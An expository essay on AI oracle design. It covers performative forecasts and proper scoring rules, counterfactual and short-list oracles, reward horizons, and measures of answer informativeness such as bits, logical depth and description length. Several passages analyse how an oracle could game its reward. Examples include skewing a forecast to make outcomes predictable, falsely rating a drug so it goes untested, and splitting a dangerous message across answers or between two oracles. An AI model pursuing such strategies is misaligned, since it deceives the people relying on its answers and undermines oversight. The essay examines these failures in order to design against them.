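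A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for some questions and not others. An investor wants to know what a share will actually cost, and this forecast gives the wrong number because it leaves out its own effect on the price. It may be more useful to a government that asks how many people will catch a disease. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use Covid-19 as an example of a self-defeating forecast. A warning of rising infections leads to social distancing or vaccination, which prevents many of the infections. The counterfactual oracle would report how many infections to expect if nobody heard its warning, which is a good guide to whether the government should act.

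Questioners can also choose a quantity that is worth predicting for the case where nobody reads the answer. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, which judged proposed questions for oracles, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. The questioner commits to having people do the work whenever the answer is erased, and the oracle forecasts what they would produce. This gives much richer answers than a single number. But the automatic scorer then has to measure how closely the forecast resembles the work people actually produce, and even a perfect forecast is only as good as that work.

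### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The investor would prefer an oracle that reports 10.5, the profit after everyone has read the report. Ordinary proper scoring rules do not reliably produce such forecasts, even when the forecast only modestly influences the outcome.

Suppose an oracle forecasts the chance that a town's shops will run out of bread. If it publishes a forecast of 0.7, the actual chance is 0.7. Each ten percentage points added to the forecast raises the actual chance by two percentage points, because people stock up. Under the quadratic rule, the oracle scores best by reporting about 0.77, which makes the actual chance about 0.71. Its expected score is then −0.207, slightly better than the −0.21 it would get for honestly reporting 0.7. The score improves because the exaggerated forecast makes the outcome more predictable, and this slightly outweighs the penalty for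 the lost accuracy.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scoring rule under which misreporting an unaffected outcome always lowers the expected score. For any such rule, some situations have exactly one fixed point, but another report scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best report is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. For yes-or-no questions under the quadratic rule, if changing the forecast shifts the actual probability by a fifth as much, as in the bread example, the best report can be wrong by up to ten percentage points.

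They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best report and the actual probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps, was 0.10. These are toy worlds with a simple linear response, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence can find a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the penalty for a small misreport then varies enormously with the probability. It might be far larger near two-thirds than near one half, so a system trained on the rule could be poor at forecasting evenly balanced events. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every world with a given limit on influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative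 Binary Prediction*, had also found that proper rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts. In his model, which allows audits, he constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive.

Oesterheld and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that keep the oracle from considering its own influence. The developers publish a forecast, observe the results, fit the next forecast to those results as if they were fixed, and repeat. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read a forecast, the successive forecasts are 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, approaching 10.5. The oracle eventually becomes accurate without choosing forecasts for their effect on the world.

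The process may still settle on a bad fixed point. In the bank example, it ends at 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it is above, so an arbitrary first forecast determines whether the bank will probably fail. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a further difficulty, which arises when a model learns from a sample of people who react to its predictions, such as an app's existing users, and then makes predictions about a larger population. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until more people use it. The paper finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

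### Forecasts for each possible response

Some questions have no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct once it is published. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above one half, and does nothing otherwise. In their example, the outbreak happens exactly when there is no distancing. Publishing a forecast above one half therefore makes the actual probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

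The oracle can be accurate if it reports two probabilities, 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice, so specifying that choice removes the influence. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

Although a correct answer now exists, the oracle may still have a reason not to give it. In an illustration using numbers from one of Boeken and colleagues' examples, a doctor gives whichever of two drugs the oracle rates more highly. The first drug cures half of patients and the second a quarter. If the oracle reports these rates honestly, the doctor gives the first drug, and the expected quadratic score is −0.25. If it instead rates the first drug at 20%, the doctor gives the second, whose results are easier to forecast, and the expected score rises to −0.19. The false rating goes undetected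 because nobody takes the first drug.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee honest answers across situations of this kind, unless they give the same score whatever happens. The oracle gains by steering people towards predictable outcomes only because the quadratic rule penalises uncertainty as well as misreporting. One remedy Boeken and colleagues propose is to estimate the penalty for uncertainty from the results and remove it, leaving only the penalty for misreporting.

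The doctor's oracle would then gain nothing by lying about the first drug, but it wouldn't be penalized for lying either, since the penalty still covers only the drug that patients take. The estimate also needs at least two results for each choice people make, all following the same forecast. A traffic service could collect these easily, but a forecast of a bank's failure yields only one result.

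All these precautions have drawbacks, and many questions don't need them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes sorting predictive systems by how strongly they change their surroundings and how serious the changes would be. By this standard, a forecast of bread sales needs much less care than a forecast about a bank.

### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that the designers believe are harmless, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. The oracle might still prefer an answer that would get it released, but no such answer is on the list.

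In one of their examples, the question is which company's shares will perform best over the next week, and the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company. First place earns 1 and last place earns 0.

People act on this answer, so it can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". The list the oracle chooses from includes a blank answer, which stands for saying nothing. A question meets the condition if the answer that would be best when people read the blank is still the best when they read the oracle's choice.

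Suppose that if the oracle said nothing, share A would rise by 5%, share B by 3%, and all others by less. If being named adds one percentage point, naming B raises its gain only to 4%, so A is still the best answer. If being named adds three points, naming B raises its gain to 6%, which beats A. Either answer would then earn a full score, so the oracle would be deciding the winner rather than predicting it. The questioner has to know roughly how strongly the market reacts to tell which case applies.

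A questioner who bases the reward on later events can also ask questions with no obvious right answer. To choose which of several research projects to fund, the questioner can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. Judges can decide what counts as "better" entirely subjectively, although an oracle might then earn its reward by pleasing them.

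Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits the harm it can do but doesn't remove its motive. A single "yes" to the question of whether a bank will fail could start a run. A list can also include only answers that somebody has thought of. Designers could instead allow any message below a certain length, but then they would have to guess how short a dangerous message could be. Combining short answers can also make them dangerous. If five bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, or ten bits, the questioner might ask two oracles for five bits each. Unless someone can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

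### Extracting estimates of expected utility

*Optimiser to Oracle* (Armstrong, 2015) combines a one-bit answer with erasure to put questions to a different kind of system, one that maximises whatever utility function people give it. The questioner wants to know whether a possible event X, such as the town repairing its east road, would raise the expected value of a utility function v by more than some amount c.

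The system can output only 1 or 0. Armstrong modifies v so that the system considers only worlds where nobody sees its output, and values them as though X happened if it outputs 1 and did not happen if it outputs 0. He also subtracts c for an output of 1. An output of 1 is therefore worth E(v | X) − c to the system and an output of 0 is worth E(v | not X), so it outputs 1 exactly when X would raise the expected value of v by more than c.

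In practice, people almost always see the output. They can estimate the size of the effect by asking again with different values of c. Ten well-chosen questions narrow the range of possible sizes about a thousandfold.

Armstrong sees the method's main advantage as getting the truth out of an AI system without having to define "truth". It also doesn't require anyone to measure the outcome afterwards. But it assumes that the system reliably maximises any function people give it, and developers can assume much less about a system they have trained on scores. The method also reveals only the system's estimate, which may be wrong.

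### Rewarding one answer or the total

The safety of these designs also depends on how much of the future counts towards the reward. If an oracle earns one point for each correct answer, it gets one point for listing all four open roads into town, but it can get four by naming one road at a time and waiting for the next question. An oracle that maximises its total therefore gains by getting people to ask more questions, and easier ones. In the extreme case, this leads to the universe of tiny questioners that Yudkowsky imagined in *Dreams of Friendliness*.

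The direction of this incentive depends on the scoring rule. Scores under the quadratic penalty are never above zero, so each new question can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. An oracle that maximised this total would do best if people stopped asking questions, so it might give answers that discourage them from asking. Using the average score instead of the total removes the incentive to change the number of questions, but the oracle still gains if people ask easier ones.

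Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that an oracle that picks its answers from a short list should care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that are each harmless on their own. With this restriction, the oracle gains nothing by influencing later questions, because the current question is already fixed when it answers.

Defining a reward for each answer separately is easier than making sure that training produces a system that optimizes only for the reward on its current answer. Developers usually compare systems by their results over many questions. If one system's answers lead users to ask easier questions, its results will look better, and developers may select it for that reason without noticing. They can prevent this by choosing the questions before training begins, but then they have to guess what people will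 want to ask.

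## Answers that only copy: restating the question, the data or a source

An oracle rewarded only for accuracy can say "the east road is either open or closed" and get full marks. The natural repair is to reward true answers for how much they tell the questioner. The usual unit for this is the bit. An answer carries one bit if it halves the number of equally likely possibilities, two bits if it leaves a quarter of them, and so on. In general, a statement that had probability p before the oracle made it carries

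I = log₂(1/p) bits.

The four roads into town have 2⁴ = 16 equally likely combinations of open and closed, so:

- a full list of the open roads leaves one combination and carries 4 bits;
- "the east road is open" leaves eight and carries 1 bit;
- "at least one road is open" rules out only the case where every road is closed, and carries about 0.09 bits;
- "the open roads are those that are open" rules out nothing and carries 0 bits.

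Most people would put these answers in the same order. The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap worked out this measure in 1952 for the sentences of a simple formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) points out that a contradiction has probability 0 and so carries infinitely many bits. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this awkward consequence, writing that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". An oracle rewarded only for the number of bits in its answers would constantly contradict itself, so the reward has to depend on truth as well.

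Paying for bits only when the statement is true leaves a smaller problem. An oracle that knows nothing about the roads can claim that the east road is open, be right half the time, and expect half a bit for a guess. It is better to have the oracle report a probability for each combination, and to reward it with

log₂(reported probability of the actual combination ÷ its probability beforehand).

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with a different zero point, so honest reports still score best. An oracle with no knowledge now has an expected score of at most 0. One that is 90% sure about each road has an expected score of 2.12 bits if it reports on all four, 0.53 if it reports on one, and 0 if it states a tautology. The reward that Damani and colleagues used ranks these three answers in the opposite order.

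Requiring an answer to be exactly true is sometimes too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer whose event will have exactly 200 guests. "There will be 201" is false, but it helps the caterer more than "between 100 and 200", which is true. For numerical answers, a score that gives credit for being close, such as the quadratic rule, works better than counting the bits in true statements.

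### Why the raw data scores highest

Each fact that the questioner could not have predicted adds bits, so an oracle with no restrictions on its answers scores best by giving all the information it has.

Suppose the oracle watches the roads through a camera. A high-definition colour frame has about 6.2 million brightness values. If sensor noise makes even the last binary digit of each value unpredictable, one frame carries more than 6 million bits. The list of open roads carries only 4, so the oracle would answer with the camera feed instead.

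Nearly all of those bits are worthless. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett points out that a string's information content is highest when the string looks like a series of coin tosses, so information content is best thought of as a measure of randomness. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point with photographs of animals in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Shuffling the pixels at random produces an image with a lot of information in the standard sense, but nobody can learn anything from it.

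The designers could instead count only the bits that bear on the question. The uncertainty about the roads is 4 bits, so no answer could earn more than 4 on average. The feed would no longer outscore the list by millions of bits, but it would still score at least as high. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that nothing computed from a set of data can carry more information about the world than the data themselves. If the feed shows all four roads clearly, it ties with the list. If one road is hidden in fog and the list leaves it out, the feed scores higher, because the foggy pixels still contain a faint clue. So for any question, a copy of the oracle's data is among the best possible answers by this measure.

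The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a different measure, which counts only true statements as information. It scores a statement as 1 − Θ², where Θ is its distance from an exact description of the situation. Tautologies and contradictions both score 0, which is an improvement. But the top score goes to an exact description "at the agreed level of abstraction", so the list gets it if the parties agree to describe which roads are open, and the feed gets it if they agree to describe what the camera sees.

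### Kinds of trivial copy

The camera feed is an example of a trivial copy, an answer that scores well by repeating something without doing the work the questioner wanted. Which copies score well depends on the measure.

| What the oracle copies | Example | Measures under which it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "The open roads are those that are open" | Accuracy; shared words with a model answer |
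| The data | The camera feed | Information |
| A source | The council's whole traffic bulletin | Information; agreement with the source |
| The questioner's opinion | "The east road, as you thought" | Approval; agreement with the questioner's own marking |

Counting bits excludes answers that restate the question, and any reasonable length limit excludes answers that restate the data. Answers copied from a source are harder to exclude because they can be short, true and informative at once.

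Unlike the others, the last kind of answer may well be false. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains how training could produce such answers. If the people marking the answers make a mistake, "tell the truth" no longer fits all their marks, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

### Copied questions in tests of long answers

The best-measured case of a copied question comes from 2021, when researchers commonly scored paragraph-length answers by comparing them with human-written ones. A standard tool was ROUGE, a family of scores based on shared words. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this series divided by the length of the human answer, and precision is its length divided by the length of the system's answer.

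For example, suppose the question is "which roads are open?" and the human answer is "the east and west roads are open". A system that repeats the question matches three of the human answer's seven words in order, for a recall of 43%. The reply "east, west" is a complete answer but matches only two words, for a recall of 29%. Averaging recall with precision in the usual way (the harmonic mean) still puts the copied question ahead, by 55% to 44%. If the designers use recall alone, adding words can never lower the score.

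In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested this on ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One baseline only repeated the question five times. Another returned the answer to a randomly selected training question. They compared both with RAG and BART + DPR, two systems that looked up documents before answering, and with a new system of their own. The human answers to the test questions were hidden, so they have no test score.

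| Answer | ROUGE-L on validation questions | ROUGE-L on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Answer to a random other question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |

The score was misleading at both the low and high ends of the scale. Repeating the question scored higher than RAG on both sets and higher than BART + DPR on one. An unrelated answer also scored slightly higher than RAG. The new system scored higher than the human answers, but people who saw the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, with the rest ties.

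Real systems reused words from the question, though they did not repeat it five times. In the new system's answers, 13.4% of the nouns and numbers also appeared in the question, compared with 8.3% in human answers. Asked why almost all boats are white, the system began by saying that people generally paint boats white "for obvious reasons". This overlap is weaker evidence of copying than the baseline, since an answer has to mention its subject.

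Copying from other answers worked even better than copying the question. Krishna and colleagues found that at least 81% of a sample of validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data. A program that retrieved the seven most similar training questions and pasted the longest answer to any of them scored 21.1, well above RAG and BART + DPR. The new system's score hardly depended on whether it had relevant sources. When the experimenters replaced its documents with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the score fell from 24.4 to 24.2.

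Researchers responded partly by relying more on human judges. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) reports that judges evaluating WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, could see evidence documents while they compared answers. This makes errors easier to spot. But neither this evaluation nor the one by Krishna and colleagues used experts. The judges in Krishna and colleagues' evaluation spent about two minutes on each pair of answers and often did not know the subject.

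### Copied sources in tests of summaries

More recent evaluations often check a summary against the source instead of a human reference. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example, a leaderboard that the software company Vectara has run since 2023. Vectara asks each language model to summarise a set of unpublished articles. A second model then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the article supports it, and Vectara counts summaries that score below 0.5 as hallucinations.

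This removes the reward for happening to use the same words as a human writer. It is also needed because models still add claims that the source does not support. But the safest possible summary is now the article itself, since it supports every sentence it contains. The newsletter ThePrompt objected that a model could copy parts of the article and never make a mistake.

The leaderboard lists the average length of each model's summaries alongside its hallucination rate. In August 2025, the leading models averaged between about 60 and 100 words, so they clearly were not returning whole articles. But the average length would not show whether a model had pasted the first three sentences of each article. Those sentences might be a decent summary of a news report that begins with its main points, but would be useless as a summary of a detective story. The hallucination rate would be equally good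 in both cases.

### Mathematics and the ideal reasoner

Counting bits fails in a different way when the question is mathematical. Suppose someone asks for the prime factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97. The statement "8,633 = 89 × 97" is true in every possible world, so it has probability 1 and carries 0 bits, the same as "8,633 is 8,633".

The calculation assumes a reader who already sees every logical consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Such a reader learns nothing new from a theorem, or from a valid argument, since the statement "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion" is itself a logical truth. The measure therefore gives a proof of a theorem the same score as a sentence that only repeats the theorem. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", because it seems to make mathematics pointless.

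Real readers are far from omniscient. In the talk *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) spoke of the irony of having information but lacking the computing power to use it. Even in the simplest kind of logic, which combines plain statements with "and", "or" and "not", checking an argument can take too long. Listing every combination of true and false for an argument about 60 statements takes 2⁶⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 36 years.

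*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) reviews several attempts to solve the problem. One was to say that a theorem can be psychologically new to a person even though it contains nothing new. This seems true, and Bar-Hillel and Carnap had set aside a separate notion of "psychological information for the person P", but naming this quantity does not show how to calculate it. Hintikka distinguished depth information, the standard measure, from surface information, which a reasoner can calculate and which grows as they make deductions. His proposal covers only some arguments about relations between things, and still gives zero for the 60-statement example.

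D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade arguments by the temporary assumptions they require. Someone who knows that the east or west road is open, and learns that the east road is closed, can conclude directly that the west road is open. But if they know only that one of the two is open and that both lead to the market, they have to assume first that the east road is open, then that the west road is, and see that they can reach the market either way. Neither assumption is contained in the premises. Harder arguments require assumptions within assumptions. A reasoner limited to a fixed depth of nesting can check arguments in a manageable time, but the time grows with the depth allowed. On this view, a conclusion can be informative because it requires deeper nesting than the reader would have attempted. However, the grading covers only this simple logic, and most questions people would ask an oracle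 need much more.

### Counting the computation an answer saves

A more general approach is to score an answer by the work it spares the questioner:

saving = T(q) − T(q, a)

Here T(q) is the time the questioner would take to answer the question alone, and T(q, a) is the time they would take with the answer a. Someone who factorises 8,633 by trying each prime in turn needs 24 divisions to reach 89. If the answer they are given is "89 and 97", they can check it with one multiplication. If it is "8,633 is 8,633", they still need all 24 divisions.

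This also ranks the list of open roads above the camera feed. Both contain the same 4 bits, but the questioner has to study the feed to extract them. It also explains why a proof is valuable. Being told "the theorem is true" saves as much effort as a proof does if the questioner trusts the oracle completely. A questioner who doesn't would still have to find a proof, which usually takes far longer than checking one.

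Bennett had developed a related measure, logical depth, to explain what makes living things and other organised objects different from both crystals and noise. Roughly, an object is deep if a computer would need a long time to produce it from a short description. To make this exact, imagine a computer running random programs. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints x and stops, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if

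Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

This means that almost all the ways of producing x take longer than t. A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because the easiest way to produce it is to write it out in full, which is quick. The second million digits of π may be deep, since the obvious short program for them is slow, but nobody has ruled out a faster one.

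Depth looks attractive as an answer utility because it gives low scores to both noise and empty repetition. However, no program can calculate it in general, and its value depends partly on the type of computer. A more serious problem is that an oracle could earn a high score with pointless work, such as running the question through a scrambling function a billion times and printing the result. That output would probably be very deep but of no interest to anyone.

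Depth doesn't rule out pasted sources either, because it reflects the work that originally went into an object, however little work the latest copy took. Bennett told a conference that a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside the hotel probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced it, because such an object is so implausible without a civilisation to make it. By the same reasoning, an oracle could give a deep answer to any question by pasting in a difficult theorem with its proof. To prevent this, designers would have to measure depth relative to everything the questioner already has.

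Finzi and colleagues propose another way to account for the limits of real reasoners. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that learner. A rough estimate comes from training a neural network on the data and adding up how far its prediction error is above its final level throughout training. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from the rules alone. The rules and the training method are short, so by standard measures the program learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any human. Epiplexity can count what it learned as information.

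That seems a better account of what readers get from mathematics. But Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and they say it does not depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. An oracle rewarded for it could answer every question with an excellent textbook on an unrelated subject. The saving in computation avoids this problem because it is measured for a particular question, but it also depends on who is asking. For example, the factors of 8,633 would score very differently for a person with a calculator and a person with a computer.

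### Attempts to exclude copies

Subtracting points for words shared with the question or a source is the most direct way to discourage copying, but it can penalize informative answers and miss empty ones. If someone asks "is the east road open?", the answer "the east road is open" uses only words from the question, yet it gives a full bit of information. If someone asks "which roads are open?", the answer "whichever ones lack barriers" shares no words with the question and gives almost no information. A penalty on shared words mostly teaches the oracle to use synonyms. This could be dangerous when the source is about drug doses, because the exact words matter.

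Another approach is to count only what is new to the questioner, using their own probabilities to calculate the bits. Repeating the question still scores nothing, and neither does repeating a bulletin they have already read. This deals with three of the four kinds of copy, but not with copied data, because the noise in the camera feed is new to everybody. It also gives almost no credit for a correct confirmation. If the questioner is 95% sure that the east road is open, correctly agreeing with them scores only 0.07 bits. An oracle free to choose its subject would score higher by changing it, perhaps to the condition of the tarmac. The oracle also needs to know what the questioner believes, which the question alone seldom reveals.

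Limiting length is much simpler, and it excludes the camera feed without any knowledge of the questioner. But a length limit alone makes the oracle pack as many bits as it can into the space, so the reward must also count only the facts the question is about. Even then, the oracle can paste in a single sentence. Quoting the by-law word for word is right when someone asks what it says about parking in the high street. But if they ask whether they can leave a van outside the chemist's on Sunday morning, they want the oracle to apply the by-law, and the quotation leaves them to do that themselves.

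## Rewarding short answers: compression and its limits

An oracle that loses points for every character it uses has a reason to leave out whatever the questioner doesn't need. Suppose it earns one point for each bit of information about the four roads and loses 0.01 points for each bit of length, with eight bits to a character. If only the east and west roads are open, some possible answers score as follows:

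- "east, west" takes 80 bits and scores 4 − 0.8 = 3.2;
- "the open roads are those that are open" takes 304 bits and scores −3.04;
- a council bulletin of 2,000 characters that includes the list takes 16,000 bits and scores 4 − 160 = −156;
- one frame from the camera takes about 50 million bits and scores about −500,000.

This is the right order, and the designers didn't have to define copying to get it. But they have to choose the length penalty carefully, because above 0.05 points per bit even "east, west" scores lower than no answer. Deciding how to define "length" is a harder problem.

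### Description length and the shortest program

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it to a given decoder, which turns the message back into content. Kolmogorov complexity uses a computer as the decoder, so the complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts (Grünwald and Vitányi, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2008). Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

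A row of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string.

No program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits, and print that string. The short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So nobody can check in general that an oracle has found the shortest answer. In practice, people use the output length of a compression program such as gzip as a rough substitute for K(x).

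The minimum description length principle applies the same idea to theories. Jorma Rissanen proposed it in 1978, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises it as the claim that the shortest description of the data is also their best explanation. In its early form, the principle recommends the theory that minimises

(length of the theory) + (length of the data, described with the theory's help).

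A complicated theory makes the first part long, and a theory that fits badly makes the second part long.

The second part is closely related to the logarithmic scoring rule. If a theory gave the actual outcome probability p, an efficient code can record that outcome in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a better forecaster is also a better compressor. *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* proposes an oracle that only predicts sequences, and a commenter there suggested using compression to test how well such an oracle predicts.

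### A thousand days of road closures

Suppose the council asks on which of the past 1,000 days the east road was closed. The road closed every seventh day, with ten exceptions. The oracle could describe the record in several ways:

| Description | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| One bit for each day | 1,000 bits |
| The number of closed days, then a code for which days they were | 600 bits |
| The weekly rule, then a code for the ten exceptions | the rule + 78 bits |
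| The weekly rule alone | the rule |

The ten exceptions take 78 bits because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten days out of 1,000, and log₂ of that number is just under 78. In English, the rule might be "Closed every seventh day from day 3", which is 35 characters, or 280 bits. Together, the rule and the exceptions take 358 bits, a little over a third of the full table.

The principle works well here because it leads the oracle to find the weekly pattern, which is probably the most useful thing to know about the record, without anyone telling the oracle to look for weeks.

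The weekly rule alone is shorter still. Under the minimum description length principle, the oracle would also have to include the exceptions, because the description has to reproduce the whole record, but a simple length penalty might let it omit them. Suppose the oracle earns one point for each day it reports correctly and loses 0.2 points per bit. Including the exceptions would earn 10 points and lose 15.6, so the oracle leaves them out and still reports about 99% of the days correctly. If those were the ten days when the river flooded the road, and the council is deciding whether to build a bridge, the answer omits the only days relevant to the decision.

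### Answers that look like noise

The 78-bit code for the exceptions is a single number of up to 24 digits. It gives the position of the right ten days in a list of every possible choice of ten days. The council would need special software to decode it, and one misread digit would give a different set of days.

Any efficient code has this problem. A fully compressed answer looks like a series of coin tosses, because the oracle could use any remaining pattern to shorten it further. Ordinary language, by contrast, is very redundant, which is why people can read a sentence with a smudged word.

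A score based only on length can even rank the code above an explanation. Suppose all ten exceptions fell on days when the river was high, and the council already has the river records. The oracle could add "and when the river passed two metres", which takes 288 bits. This explains why the road closed and is shorter than listing the ten days in ordinary figures, at about 380 bits, but it is much longer than the 78-bit code. With a hundred exceptions, the code would take about 464 bits and the explanation would still take 288, so the score ranks explanations higher only when they cover enough cases.

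Designers can require plain English and count the words. This rules out the 24-digit number, but it still rewards abbreviations and jargon. It also changes the goal from finding the shortest description to finding the shortest one that a certain kind of reader can follow.

### Questions that describe their own answers

Suppose N is the product of two 300-digit primes, and the questioner asks for its smallest prime factor. The factor takes about 1,000 bits to write in binary. The phrase "the smallest prime factor of N" takes 240 bits and identifies the same number. An oracle rewarded for the shortest exact description would therefore repeat the question, which is the trivial copy that the length penalty was supposed to prevent.

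The same thing can happen whenever a computer could work out the answer from the question. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) states the classical limit that, apart from a constant, a program's output is no more complex than the sum of the complexities of its input and the program itself. A very short program can find a factor of a number N by trying every possible divisor, so anyone who has N also has a short description of the factor, even though they may have no practical way to find it. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, stated in terms of programs.

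In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) suggests that we compute to turn implicit knowledge, such as a description of a number, into explicit knowledge, such as its digits. He adds that much of the value of computing may come from throwing data away, "leaving only the needle".

Designers could follow this suggestion by requiring the factor in decimal digits. But Abramsky also reports Yorick Wilks's remark that which form is useful depends on the person. Someone who has 3 × 5 may want 15, and someone who has 15 may want 3 × 5. So the designers would have to fix a form of answer for each kind of question. That is easy for factors, but "why was the road closed?" has no standard form of answer, and "because it was impassable" is short and true but explains little.

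*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) offers a more general test. The largest prime known at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which would fill about 30,000 pages if printed. Someone might claim to beat the record with "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1". This phrase describes exactly one prime, yet few people would say that the number is known. The paper proposes that the difference is speed. There is a fast method for getting the record prime's digits from its formula, but nobody knows a similarly fast method that provably finds the next prime.

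An oracle's answer passes this test only if the questioner has a fast way to turn it into explicit form. The test correctly rejects "the smallest prime factor of N", as long as nobody has a fast way to factorise N. But whether an answer passes also depends on what people know. For example, "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" would become acceptable if someone proved Cramér's conjecture, which concerns the gaps between primes.

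### The choice of decoder

The weekly rule took 280 bits in English. If the decoder expects a weekly closure, the message only has to specify which of the seven days, and this takes less than 3 bits.

The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that every string's complexity in one language is within C of its complexity in the other. This is because a program written in one language will run in the other if it comes with a translator, and the translator has a fixed length. For a long enough string, this extra length hardly matters.

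Answers are seldom long enough for estimates of their complexity to be useful. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable choices of description language would give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits. He thought this was close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, but a difference that large makes the estimate useless for a list of open roads that carries 4 bits. Compression programs don't help, since *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) reports that they do not work on strings shorter than about 100 symbols.

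In the worst case, an answer's measured length depends entirely on the choice of decoder. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any sequence there is a machine that makes it as simple as possible. A designer could build a decoder that prints the council's entire bulletin when it receives a single 1. An oracle that could choose its own code could cheat in the same way, by making a long answer count as short.

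The usual remedy is to count the decoding instructions as part of the message, as a fair compression method does according to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012). This works between computers. When a person reads the answer, the decoder is mostly what that person already knows, which the oracle doesn't supply and the answer's length doesn't include. The eleven characters of "Market days" tell a resident when the road closes, but they don't help a visitor who doesn't know when the market is. Whoever designs a length score has to assume one reader or the other, and if they assume the resident, the score will reward the oracle for giving visitors an answer they can't use.

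### Charging for computing time

An answer that repeats the question is short, but it leaves the questioner with a long calculation. Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds a charge for that time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p) + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p that print x.

Suppose the decoder can find the smallest factor of N only by trying every possible divisor. The search takes up to about 10³⁰⁰ steps, which adds nearly 1,000 bits to the 240 for repeating the question, for a total of about 1,240. Writing out the factor takes about 1,010 bits, including roughly 10 for printing time, so the oracle should give the factor.

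But the best methods for ordinary computers are much faster, needing very roughly 2¹¹⁰ steps for a number of this size. If the decoder already contains such a method, repeating the question takes only about 240 + 110 = 350 bits and wins easily. At a billion steps a second, the calculation would take about 40 million billion years, but it adds only 110 bits to the total, the equivalent of 14 characters of text.

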